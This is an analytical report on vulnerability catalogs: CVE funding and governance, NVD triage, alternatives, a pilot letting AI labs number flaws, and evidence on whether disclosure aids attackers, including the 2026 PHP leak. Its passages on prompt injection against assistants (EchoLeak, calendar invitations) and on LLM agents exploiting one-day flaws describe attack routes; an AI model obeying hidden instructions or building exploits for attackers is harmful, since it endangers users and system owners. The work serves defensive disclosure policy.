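The board is still working out how to handle its members' conflicts of interest. According to the CVE Program's published minutes of the January 2026 meeting, a member presented a conduct complaint that the existing policy didn't fit. The members favoured giving such cases to a small group of colleagues with no potential conflict. They discussed whether accepting a nominee from an organisation already on the board would look bad, then voted unanimously to interview the nominee.

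### The near-lapse of April 2025

The public learned only a day in advance that MITRE's contract for CVE and CWE was due to expire in mid-April 2025. MITRE planned to keep the website online but add no new CVEs after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The NVD and CISA's list of exploited flaws (KEV) both rely on CVE numbers, so they would soon have had no common identifier for new flaws.

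Some CNAs hold reserved numbers and could have continued assigning them for a while. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reserved blocks of numbers for this purpose. But in the autumn of 2026, more than 500 CVEs were being published worldwide each day, so a block of 1,000 would have covered about two days.

CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Matt Hartman, then the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". The distinction matters little to users, since either problem would have stopped new numbers from being issued.

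Several board members responded by announcing the CVE Foundation, a proposed new home for the program. They argued that dependence on a single government threatened CVE's neutrality and survival, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that CISA then published two documents that appeared to assert its control. CISA called itself a neutral steward and warned that privatisation or "industry capture" would erode trust in the system.

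Both arguments have some force. A foreign government may reasonably hesitate to depend on a US agency for a basic security service, particularly one facing deep cuts to its budget and staff. But if the largest software vendors paid for a foundation, they would fund the body that settles disputes about flaws in their own products. Spreading the cost among governments, charities and companies would reduce both problems, but would take much longer to arrange than one federal contract.

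In January 2026, the CVE board heard that funding would not run out in March and that planning extended well beyond then. CSO Online later reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, told the publication he understood that CVE no longer had to compete for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget. His account seems to conflict with Hartman's, but both could be right if CISA had the money in April 2025 but had not guaranteed it for later years.

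Outsiders can't check how secure the new arrangement is. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections, and a request under freedom of information law had gone unanswered as of March. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that even the program's annual budget is secret. Users could rely more on an arrangement set in law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into the annual US defence bill.

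CISA is also losing the official who has defended it in public. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs its vulnerability response work and sits on the CVE board, told a conference in August that the CVE program was financially sound. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by late October she was preparing to leave.

### More than 100,000 records in 2026

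*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the program's data, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts already exceeded a September forecast of 96,000 for the entire year, cited in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Most of the new records therefore describe flaws that nobody will exploit, but a CNA still has to process each record before anyone knows which flaws those are.

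Some of the largest participants are under strain. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August, which one of its staff believed was already an annual record for any CNA. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Cerkovnik predicted the program would "find a way to scale", but Katie Noble, a board member who leads product security response at Intel, doubted it could keep up.

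They may be thinking of different tasks. The program has issued twice as many numbers in a year, so it can evidently scale up that task. It is less clear that anyone can check so many records, given that MITRE assigned numbers to invented SQLite flaws that July. A catalog full of unreliable entries would hurt users more than one that was a few weeks late.

CISA published a plan on 22 September for what it calls a "Quality Era". The plan divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and record content. Possible measures include how quickly the program resolves conflicts of interest, how many records meet defined criteria and how often records need correction after publication. Mascellino reports that CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

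*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports complaints from experts that CISA hadn't released its starting figures or dealt with software identifiers, the standard product names that let a scanner match a record to an installed program. Without the starting figures, nobody outside CISA can tell whether the records are improving. For agents, a complete record would also need to include details such as the model version and the tools available.

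### What the NVD no longer analyses

Until 15 April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE in the NVD. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets a government definition of "critical" (NIST, 2026). Other CVEs still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority".

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions, which had risen 263% since 2020. If 100,000 records were submitted in a year, the same output would cover only about 42% of them. NIST also gave up on clearing its backlog, which dated from early 2024. It set aside about 29,000 unanalysed records published before March 2026 and will return to them only if it has the resources.

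Much agent software probably falls outside the priority groups. A small open-source framework for building agents may have no federal users, and its flaws would be added to the list of exploited ones only after an attack. A coding agent might qualify as critical software, because the definition covers programs designed to run with elevated privileges. But the definition dates from 2021, before such agents were in common use, and someone at NIST would have to decide that it applies.

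If a low-priority flaw is found in such a framework and the CNA doesn't list the affected versions in a form that scanners can use, a company could run the software without receiving any alert. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, which it schedules as resources allow. A company with only a few agent products could do this, but it would already need to know about the flaw. It would do better to keep a list of its agent software and read each project's advisories.

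Users also lose a second opinion, because NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw if the CNA has supplied a score. Under the new policy, EchoLeak would normally have only Microsoft's score and not the NVD's lower one. As Microsoft's higher score shows, vendors don't always play down their flaws, but one that did would now be less likely to face a public correction.

NIST may change the system again. In August it asked for advice on modernising the NVD. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes structural changes.

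### Alternatives to CVE

The European Union's database, run by its cybersecurity agency ENISA, is the most established alternative, but it uses CVE numbers. ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho said in August 2026 that the database didn't duplicate CVE and that he didn't expect another model to emerge. Using CVE numbers avoids the old problem of one flaw having several unconnected names, but Europe would need a new source of shared numbers if the US program stopped.

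An anonymous source told CSO Online that some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a system funded by the US government. The source also described discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. If that happened and the two sets of identifiers weren't linked, a company selling an agent in Europe and the United States might have to track each flaw twice.

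GCVE, a system run by Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, is more independent. Organisations that join it can issue their own identifiers without requesting blocks of numbers from a central body, so one expired contract can't stop all of them from issuing identifiers. This also weakens central control over what counts as a vulnerability and how to describe it. GCVE carries CVE records too, so people who never use its own identifiers can still use it as a copy of the existing data.

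The CVE Foundation would keep CVE but change who governs it. Its plans became less urgent once CVE's funding was secure, and Allor asked CSO Online, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" The Foundation could still push for reform from inside the board, but it would have no working replacement ready if CISA suddenly withdrew.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, proposes separating the shared catalog from national programs more thoroughly. A new Global Vulnerability Catalog would assign identifiers and keep the basic records, with money and representation from many governments, industry and charities. National or regional programs would provide everything else, such as severity analysis or advice to local companies. If one country's program lapsed, the shared identifiers would remain intact. The new catalog would preserve all existing CVE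 identifiers, so companies wouldn't have to rebuild their tools.

This is the most convincing of the four designs because it protects the one function that every other service needs. But it depends on the US government leading talks to share control of a program that CISA says it should run itself. The proposal could also fail if governments agreed that the catalog was a public good but each waited for another to pay.

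### Letting OpenAI and Anthropic number other people's flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic can already assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. In the summer of 2026, the CVE Program also gave them temporary permission to do the same for flaws that their models find in some other organisations' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for this permission in addition to the ordinary CNA rules.

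The lab must have reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. The record must include a CWE class, information about affected versions, and a link to the product's code or download page. The lab should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said they don't want such proposals. It shouldn't assign a number if the product doesn't support the vulnerable set-up or if that set-up has little relevance in practice. The invented SQLite flaws would not have met the requirement for reproducible evidence.

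The lab then has to find out who has the right to number the flaw:

- If the supplier is itself a CNA, the lab can't assign a number.
- If the supplier's security policy names another CNA, the lab has to work with that one unless its terms are too restrictive.
- If the supplier isn't a CNA, the lab must tell it that it can choose any CNA. The lab can assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

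The 72-hour rule prevents an unresponsive supplier from keeping a flaw out of the catalog. But a volunteer who maintains a project alone could receive a report on Friday evening and see the record published on Monday evening, because the rule doesn't require the lab to wait for a fix. Another condition requires labs to minimise the time a flaw is public but unpatched, so labs largely decide how long to wait beyond the 72 hours.

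These rules avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI can't use the pilot to publish CVEs against Claude Code, because Anthropic is a CNA, and Anthropic can't do so against OpenAI's Codex. The rules don't protect a small open-source agent that competes with both and has no CNA. A competitor could write the official description of a flaw in that agent unless its maintainers recruited another CNA within three days.

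The pilot also creates a conflict of interest over the labs' reputations. When a lab's model finds a flaw, the lab's staff can validate it and assess its severity, and the lab can then advertise the number of CVEs as proof of the model's skill. The conditions call for human validation but don't require the validator to be independent of the lab. The pilot also doesn't change the older conflict, in which each lab makes the first decision on flaws in its own agents.

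Anthropic has a separate programme with a much lower bar for sending reports. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends unreviewed, model-written reports to open-source projects that have opted in. This may be reasonable for maintainers who want early warning, since the reports are private and not catalog entries, but they have to do the checking that the pilot assigns to the lab.

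The trial lasts six months and ends with a formal review, which would fall in late January 2027 if the trial began when Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. In August the board asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit, according to CVE Program minutes. The program appears to have published no results from the trial by early December.

VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That figure doesn't show how many of the CVE IDs Anthropic assigned itself or how many of the records were accurate. The review would be more informative if it gave the share of the labs' records that were later rejected or corrected, and how often suppliers answered within 72 hours.

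### Vendors behind the AI catalogs

OWASP is a non-profit, and volunteers write its lists. Companies sponsor its AI work, and many of the volunteers' employers sell security products. A sponsor can benefit without influencing any particular entry. For example, a company that sells filters for hostile prompts gains whenever a customer learns that prompt injection is the leading risk.

So many people work on OWASP's lists that one company would have trouble promoting its own speciality. But rival vendors all benefit if customers think agents are dangerous and need additional products, and adding more vendors does not offset that shared bias. Contributors who buy security products, or who build agents and have to pay for the protections, are more likely to object to an exaggerated risk.

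MITRE is also a non-profit and doesn't sell products that guard agents, but its contributors often do, including Zenity, which helped write ATLAS's agent techniques. This doesn't make the techniques false, and Zenity's researchers probably knew more about them than anyone at MITRE. But vendors tend to study attacks that their products can detect, so their involvement may affect which techniques MITRE hears about first. The banks that have contributed more recently help offset this because they have to defend their own agents.

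A different risk is that trouble at MITRE could affect three catalogs at once, because it operates CVE (which numbers flaws), CWE (which names types of mistakes) and ATLAS (which describes attacks). ATLAS data is public, so anyone could keep a copy, but it would soon be out of date because MITRE adds techniques so often.

AVID has less of a commercial conflict, because a non-profit runs it and it covers failures such as bias as well as security flaws. Each AVID report describes one observed failure, while a vulnerability entry describes a more general problem that reports can support. Adding the two together would count some problems more than once, so the total isn't comparable to a count of CVEs. AVID's main weakness is that a small organisation relying on donated work may struggle to review new failures as fast as researchers publish them.

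Promptfoo's database has the clearest conflict of interest. It summarises research on the kinds of attack that Promptfoo's own tools test for, so a reader who finds an alarming entry is already on the website of a company that can test for it. That can be convenient, and readers can check the summaries against the original papers.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, so the database's owner now also makes models and agents that the entries may describe. OpenAI could use the research to improve its products, but it also has a reason to prefer mild descriptions of their flaws and thorough coverage of flaws in competitors' products. Readers could check for such bias by comparing entries on OpenAI's models with the original papers and with entries on similar attacks against other companies' models.

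### A checklist for judging a curator

A conflict of interest isn't always a reason to reject a catalog, since the people who know most about a flaw often work for a company that gains or loses from it. These checks can help a reader decide how far to trust the entries:

- **Independence:** Find out whether the curator, its owner or its main contributors sell a remedy for the listed problems or make the affected products. If they do, compare a few entries with an outside account, including at least one about the curator's own product.
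- **Corrections:** Look for a public way to dispute an entry, a deadline for answering and someone other than the original author who can decide. Withdrawn entries should stay visible with a reason, so that users can remove them from their own tools.
- **Funding:** Check who pays, when the money runs out and whether one sponsor could end the work. CVE does badly here even after its rescue, because its contract and budget are secret.
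- **Open data:** Try to download the whole catalog, including its history. The licence should let another organisation continue the work if the curator stops.
- **Updates:** Measure the delay between the publication of several well-known flaws and their appearance in the catalog. A recent date on the front page can mislead, since MITRE took more than a year to add EchoLeak to ATLAS while it was adding many other entries.

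## Whether publishing software flaws has helped attackers

Companies can learn from a catalog entry that they need to update their agents, but the same entry can alert attackers that anyone running the old version is exposed. The best evidence on whether companies or attackers gain more comes from conventional software, where researchers have spent more than twenty years comparing attacks before and after flaws were published.

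### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

People who found a flaw used to tell the vendor and wait for a fix, sometimes indefinitely. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes how frustration with slow vendors led to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq in the 1990s. Finders posted details there, sometimes with attack instructions, whether or not a patch existed, a practice called full disclosure. According to *Lessons learned* (Stewart and Cross, 2013), its supporters argue that it lets users protect themselves at once and stops vendors from dismissing a problem as hypothetical.

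Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes when an update is ready. Supporters think earlier publication would mainly help attackers. Most versions include a deadline, because a vendor without one may never fix the flaw. CERT/CC, which mediates between finders and vendors, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, with extensions for difficult fixes.

Others would rather keep flaws secret. Securosis' *Research Revisited* argues that making a flaw harder to find will stop some attackers, because attackers vary in skill. Secrecy is easiest to justify when the owner also fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it.

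The case against publication holds only if attackers didn't already know about the flaw, learn something useful from the record, and act faster than defenders respond. If attackers already know about the flaw, for example, withholding the record mostly keeps defenders ignorant.

### Whether attackers already know

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned the first claim into a calculation. Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Publishing it leads to attacks that do a certain amount of damage, C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case a few attackers exploit it privately, doing damage C_priv, until it becomes public anyway. If p is the probability of such a rediscovery, publishing reduces the expected damage only when:

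p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 91%. Even if they do equal damage, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla estimated p from the ages of flaws in a public database. If researchers were using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer as the program gets older. He found only weak evidence of this, and even on the most favourable reading, half of a program's flaws would remain undiscovered after two and a half years. With so many flaws left, two people would rarely find the same one. He also considered the case where someone eventually finds every flaw. Postponing the damage would still have some value, so at a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were at least about 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher.

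The low estimate of p assumes that people search more or less at random. In a 2004 email exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Ozment then checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and at least 14 of these (7.7%) had two or three independent finders before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount because it leaves out people who found a flaw but didn't report it.

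Ozment suggests that different people find the same flaw because they use similar tools and because, when a new type of mistake becomes known, many of them look for it in the same popular products. Both reasons apply to agents. The EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks used much the same idea against different companies' assistants within months of each other.

Still, Ozment's 7.7% rediscovery figure is far below the 50% or 91% that Rescorla's formula would require. It covers only the time Microsoft took to write a patch, usually a few months, and counts people who reported flaws, not people who exploited them. It shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but not that publishing flaws does more good than harm. Franz also objected on Bugtraq that one major exploit can do as much damage as thousands or even millions of smaller ones. If so, an average across all flaws is a poor guide to any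 serious one.

Attackers have known about some flaws before the public did. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such attacks in data from the security company Symantec. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to CVE numbers and searched download records from 11 million computers to see whether the files had appeared before the flaws were disclosed. They found that attackers had exploited 18 flaws before their disclosure between 2008 and 2011, and 11 of these were not previously known as zero-days.

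Attacks on the 18 flaws had lasted 312 days on average by the time the flaws were disclosed. Attacks on one flaw, later used by the Stuxnet worm, had lasted about 30 months. Secrecy gave users no protection from these attackers, but attacks on 15 of the flaws each reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, partly because it couldn't detect attacks through websites, so the true number of zero-days was higher.

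### What attackers gain from publication

Bilge and Dumitras recorded between 2 and 100,000 times as many attacks on these flaws after disclosure as before. The counts aren't quite comparable, because the earlier ones are downloads of a malicious file and the later ones are detections by antivirus software. Attackers also had a working exploit for every flaw in the group, which isn't true of most flaws. Some flaws may have become public because attacks were already spreading, in which case part of the increase would have happened anyway. But the increases are so large that these problems probably don't explain all of them.

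Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used a more balanced sample. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attacks on them in traffic to 14 honeypots. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to identify. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws became public during that time, so the researchers could compare attacks on secret, published and patched flaws.

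Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In a simple comparison of changes over time, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. In a regression that controlled for differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks, and patches were associated with an increase of 0.17. When the researchers also controlled for the time since publication and patching, patches for known flaws again reduced attacks. The evidence that publication increases attacks is fairly consistent, but the estimated effect of a patch depends on the method.

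On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw's publication if it had no patch, and 16 days after if it had one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. The exact figures are uncertain because the honeypot data covers only 58 days in all, and vendors may have been quicker to patch the flaws that most attracted attackers. If the inference is right, leaving details out of a catalog can't keep a flaw secret once its patch is public.

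Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, instead used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary from Temple University. Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that finders had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws they had first disclosed privately.

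With full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. They also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis of 960 clients, found slightly fewer attacks with full disclosure. In LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham interpret the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure also made defenders act sooner. They caution against reading the results as a case for limited disclosure.

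That explanation is plausible, but alerts record attempts, not successful break-ins. The same number of attempts could do more harm if more of them came before firms had any protection. Full disclosure also had a stronger effect when many flaws appeared at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overloaded security teams. Security teams have had few quiet periods since CVEs surged in 2026.

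Attackers may gain more from working exploit code than from a description of the flaw. Rescorla cites earlier research by Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions while only a description was public and a sharp increase once attack tools were available. In their data, total incidents grew roughly with the square root of time, so about half of a year's incidents would happen in the first three months. Arora and colleagues point out that the sample was very small.

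A later example is Mirai, malware that took over internet-connected devices in 2016. SecurityWeek reported that copycat versions followed the release of its source code. None of this work compares similar flaws with and without published code, so it can't show how much of the damage the code caused. It still gives catalog operators a reason to treat a working exploit more cautiously than a product name and version number.

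### How quickly vendors and users respond

Publication puts pressure on vendors. Ozment summarises a study by Arora and others in which immediate disclosure made vendors more likely to release a patch and to release it sooner. In a related mathematical model, the best policy for society was to disclose after a deadline somewhat shorter than the vendor would choose, rather than immediately or never.

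Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan used a model to find that the right deadline depends on the flaw's risk, the difficulty of the patch and the number of users. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. Prompt injection often has this problem because the same method may work against many companies' agents.

Users can take a long time to install a patch after a vendor releases it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. Attackers have often been faster. Of the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras saw exploited after disclosure, 42% were first attacked within 30 days. In October 2026, attacks on two PHP flaws began in earnest shortly after the patches came out.

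However, VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. The 13% in the honeypot study isn't comparable, because it counts any attempt against a decoy computer. Publishing a flaw therefore usually leads to no known attacks, but if the flaw is attractive to attackers, they can exploit it before many users install the fix.

### An example with 1,000 systems

An invented example shows how much patching speed matters. Suppose 1,000 systems have the same flaw and a few attackers already know about it. While the flaw is unpublished, each system has a 0.1% chance per day of being compromised. Publication raises this to 1%, but users can start installing a patch if there is one.

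If users patch at a steady rate, the number compromised after t days is:

1,000 × a ÷ (a + p) × (1 − e^(−(a + p)t))

Here a is the daily attack rate and p is the daily patching rate. If half of the remaining systems patch every 10 days, p is 0.693 ÷ 10, or about 0.069.

| Situation | Daily attack risk | Time for half the remaining systems to patch | Compromised in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished, no patch | 0.1% | – | 86 |
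| Published with a patch | 1% | 3 days | 41 |
| Published with a patch | 1% | 10 days | 126 |
| Published with a patch | 1% | 90 days | 450 |
| Published, no patch | 1% | – | 593 |

In this example, publication makes attacks ten times as likely but more than halves the damage if users patch quickly. It breaks even if half of the remaining systems patch about every six and a half days. If publication raised the daily risk to 5% instead, half would have to patch every 1.3 days. The 90-day row is closest to what Moody's found, if "typically" means that about half of systems are patched by then.

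The comparison with secrecy is incomplete, because 914 systems are still vulnerable after the 90 days of secrecy. Suppose the vendor then publishes the flaw with a patch, and half of the remaining systems install it every 10 days. Attackers will compromise about 115 more systems, for a total of about 201. If the patch was ready from the start, waiting was a mistake, because immediate publication would have led to only 126 compromised systems. But if the vendor needed the 90 days to write the patch, publishing at the start would have led to about 645. This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure, and it supports secrecy only until a patch is ready.

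Supporters of full disclosure could reply that a vendor under public pressure wouldn't take 90 days to release a patch. If immediate publication got the patch out in 10 days, the total would be about 209, almost the same as for waiting. A finder's choice may therefore depend on the vendor's past behavior.

The result also assumes that attackers already know about the flaw. If nobody else has found it, keeping it quiet for 90 days does no harm. The finder is usually unsure whether anyone has. If there were a one in ten chance that attackers knew, the expected number compromised during those days would be about 9, well below even the 41 under rapid patching. This is essentially Rescorla's argument, and it gets weaker the longer the flaw stays open to rediscovery.

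### The PHP leak of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over servers that use PHP. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that a small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix, which changed around 200 files.

The group planned to publish two CVE records and the patches together on 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 20 October someone posted the CVE numbers and the range of affected versions on the Hacker News forum, and claimed that both flaws had the maximum severity score of 10.0. PHP's own team had scored them 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit working. On the morning of the 21st, the software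 supplier Chainguard released images containing the fix before the agreed time, which gave anyone who could read the changes a clue to the flaws.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak and the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify shipping early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. If the earliest reports are right, attempts began on 17 October, three days before the forum leak, so the leak can't have caused the first ones.

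*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm it had installed. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that the British government had 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. By 26 October, SC Media UK had confirmed successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

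Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. A quiet outcome could mean that people patched in time or that the flaws were harder to use than feared. Either way, this was an unusually favourable case for defenders, because the patches were less than a day away when the numbers leaked and government agencies told organisations to prepare. A flaw in a little-known agent framework would get much less attention, so its users would probably patch more slowly.

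The case also shows that flaws kept secret with no deadline can go unfixed. Researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew of the issue. Publishing it then might have led to an earlier fix or an earlier attack.

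### Hosted agents, self-hosted agents and flaws with no fix

The vendor of a hosted agent can fix a flaw for every customer before publishing anything, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Customers who run software themselves have to install the fix. Dowling reports that GitLab had already patched its hosted service against a flaw from October 2026 with the maximum severity score, but companies running their own copies had to install an update.

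Rescorla noted that even under his assumptions, finding flaws may be worthwhile if the vendor can fix them without disclosing them. He doubted that this would work for software that users install, because attackers can study the patches. The vendor of a hosted agent can fix flaws without releasing a patch, so keeping them secret is more realistic than it was for software companies in 2004.

Publishing a flaw can still be useful after the vendor has silently fixed it, because customers can then check their logs for past thefts. But as with EchoLeak, the details may also apply to other companies' assistants, which may not have a fix yet. Before publishing the method, a finder should try it on similar products and give their vendors time to respond.

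Self-hosted agents are much like conventional software. Amazon fixed the consent bypass in its Strands Agents Tools, but each user had to install the new version. A fix for a coding agent that updates itself might reach most users within a few days, while a framework built into another company's product could stay out of date for months. If the framework is open source, anyone can read the fix as soon as the maintainers post it, so withholding the CVE record after that may leave more defenders than attackers unaware of the flaw.

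Some model behaviour, such as following instructions hidden in email, has no complete fix. This case would match the worst row of the table, with 593 systems compromised, if users could do nothing without a patch. But they can restrict the agent, for example by stopping it from sending data to unfamiliar addresses, and the formula counts a restriction that blocks the attack as patching. Publication helps if the record explains which restriction to apply and users can tolerate losing the feature it disables.

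The first claim in the case against publication is also weaker for AI agents, because attackers already know that models follow hidden instructions. But they may not know which fields a particular product reads or how it can send data out, so those details of an entry call for the most care.

### Delay, partial detail or restricted access

Delaying publication makes the most sense when the vendor is working on a fix and nobody has seen an attack. The catalog should set a publication date at the start and bring it forward if the details leak or attacks begin. PHP's team reserved the right to bring forward the release of its patches in the same way. Once users can install the fix, the usual reason for waiting is gone. If the only fix is on the vendor's servers, the catalog can wait a little longer while other companies check their products.

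A catalog can publish partial detail by naming the affected versions, the fix and any temporary protection while leaving out the exploit code. Users can then protect themselves and attackers get less help, though they may still work out the rest from the patch. Partial detail may also protect less against prompt injection than against memory errors, which can take considerable skill to exploit from a description. Someone who reads that an assistant obeys text in calendar invitations can write an invitation and try it. Leaving out the entry route would make this harder, but then defenders wouldn't know which channel to guard. A reasonable compromise is to publish the route along with the fix and withhold the exact wording of the attack until most users have updated.

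**Restricted access** means giving the full entry only to vendors, testers and selected defenders. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that recipients can't be cleanly divided into good and bad, and that information is hard to keep secret once anyone has it. The PHP group restricted access for ten weeks, then lost control of the information on the final day. Restriction can also favour large organisations, since a small company running the same agent may not be on the list of recipients.

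Restricting access to an entry is easiest to justify when it describes a reliable attack on a model and no fix exists, because a delay until the patch could last forever. The catalog would need to review the entry on a fixed date, or the restriction would become permanent. In the meantime, the catalog can publish a short notice naming the affected agents and the permissions users should remove.

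## How AI shortens the time from a published record to an attack

Leaving exploit code out of an entry protects users only while attackers need skill and time to write it themselves. AI agents can now do much of that work. Whether a catalog should still hold back detail depends on what agents must read to write an exploit: the record, the patch, or only the program's code.

### GPT-4 with and without the CVE description

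In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to exploit 15 known flaws. All were in open-source software, from WordPress plugins to a tool for running containers, and 14 had CVE numbers. The agent could use a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search, and had five attempts at each flaw.

When given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once, although only 40% of single attempts worked. Nine other models and two open-source scanners exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one (7%).

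The sample is small, but chance can't easily explain a gap this wide. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 62% to 96% with the description and 1% to 30% without it. But the 87% doesn't apply to CVEs in general, because the researchers dropped any flaw they couldn't reproduce.

*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) raised a more serious problem, which is that an agent with web search could have looked up the exploits. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them very simple and each linked from the flaw's NVD entry. Most of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the agent is unlikely to have relied on memory for those, but it could still have searched for them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.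 Fang and colleagues didn't publish their prompts, code or logs, so outsiders couldn't check what the agent had read.

If Rohlf is right, the agent used the description mainly to work out what to search for. Attackers as well as defenders can use a CVE number to find the same vulnerability in different databases, and cutting a sentence from a description achieves little if the same page links to an exploit.

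### Larger tests of the gap

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. It reports that agents running GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the NVD description and up to 25% with it. Over five attempts, one of the three agents did better without the description, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the recorded one. The size of the gap is uncertain, because *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists lower results for the original benchmark, at most 10% and 12.5%, and notes that a later audit found problems with the benchmark's design.

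*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 1,507 flaws, mostly memory errors, from 188 projects. An agent had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Such an input demonstrates a flaw but is well short of a usable attack. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the recorded flaws when given only the code, and around 9% when also given a description, typically about 24 words long. Adding the location of the crash, and then the patch, raised the rate further. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) warns that an input can pass the test by triggering a different defect from the recorded one, so some of these successes may be misleading.

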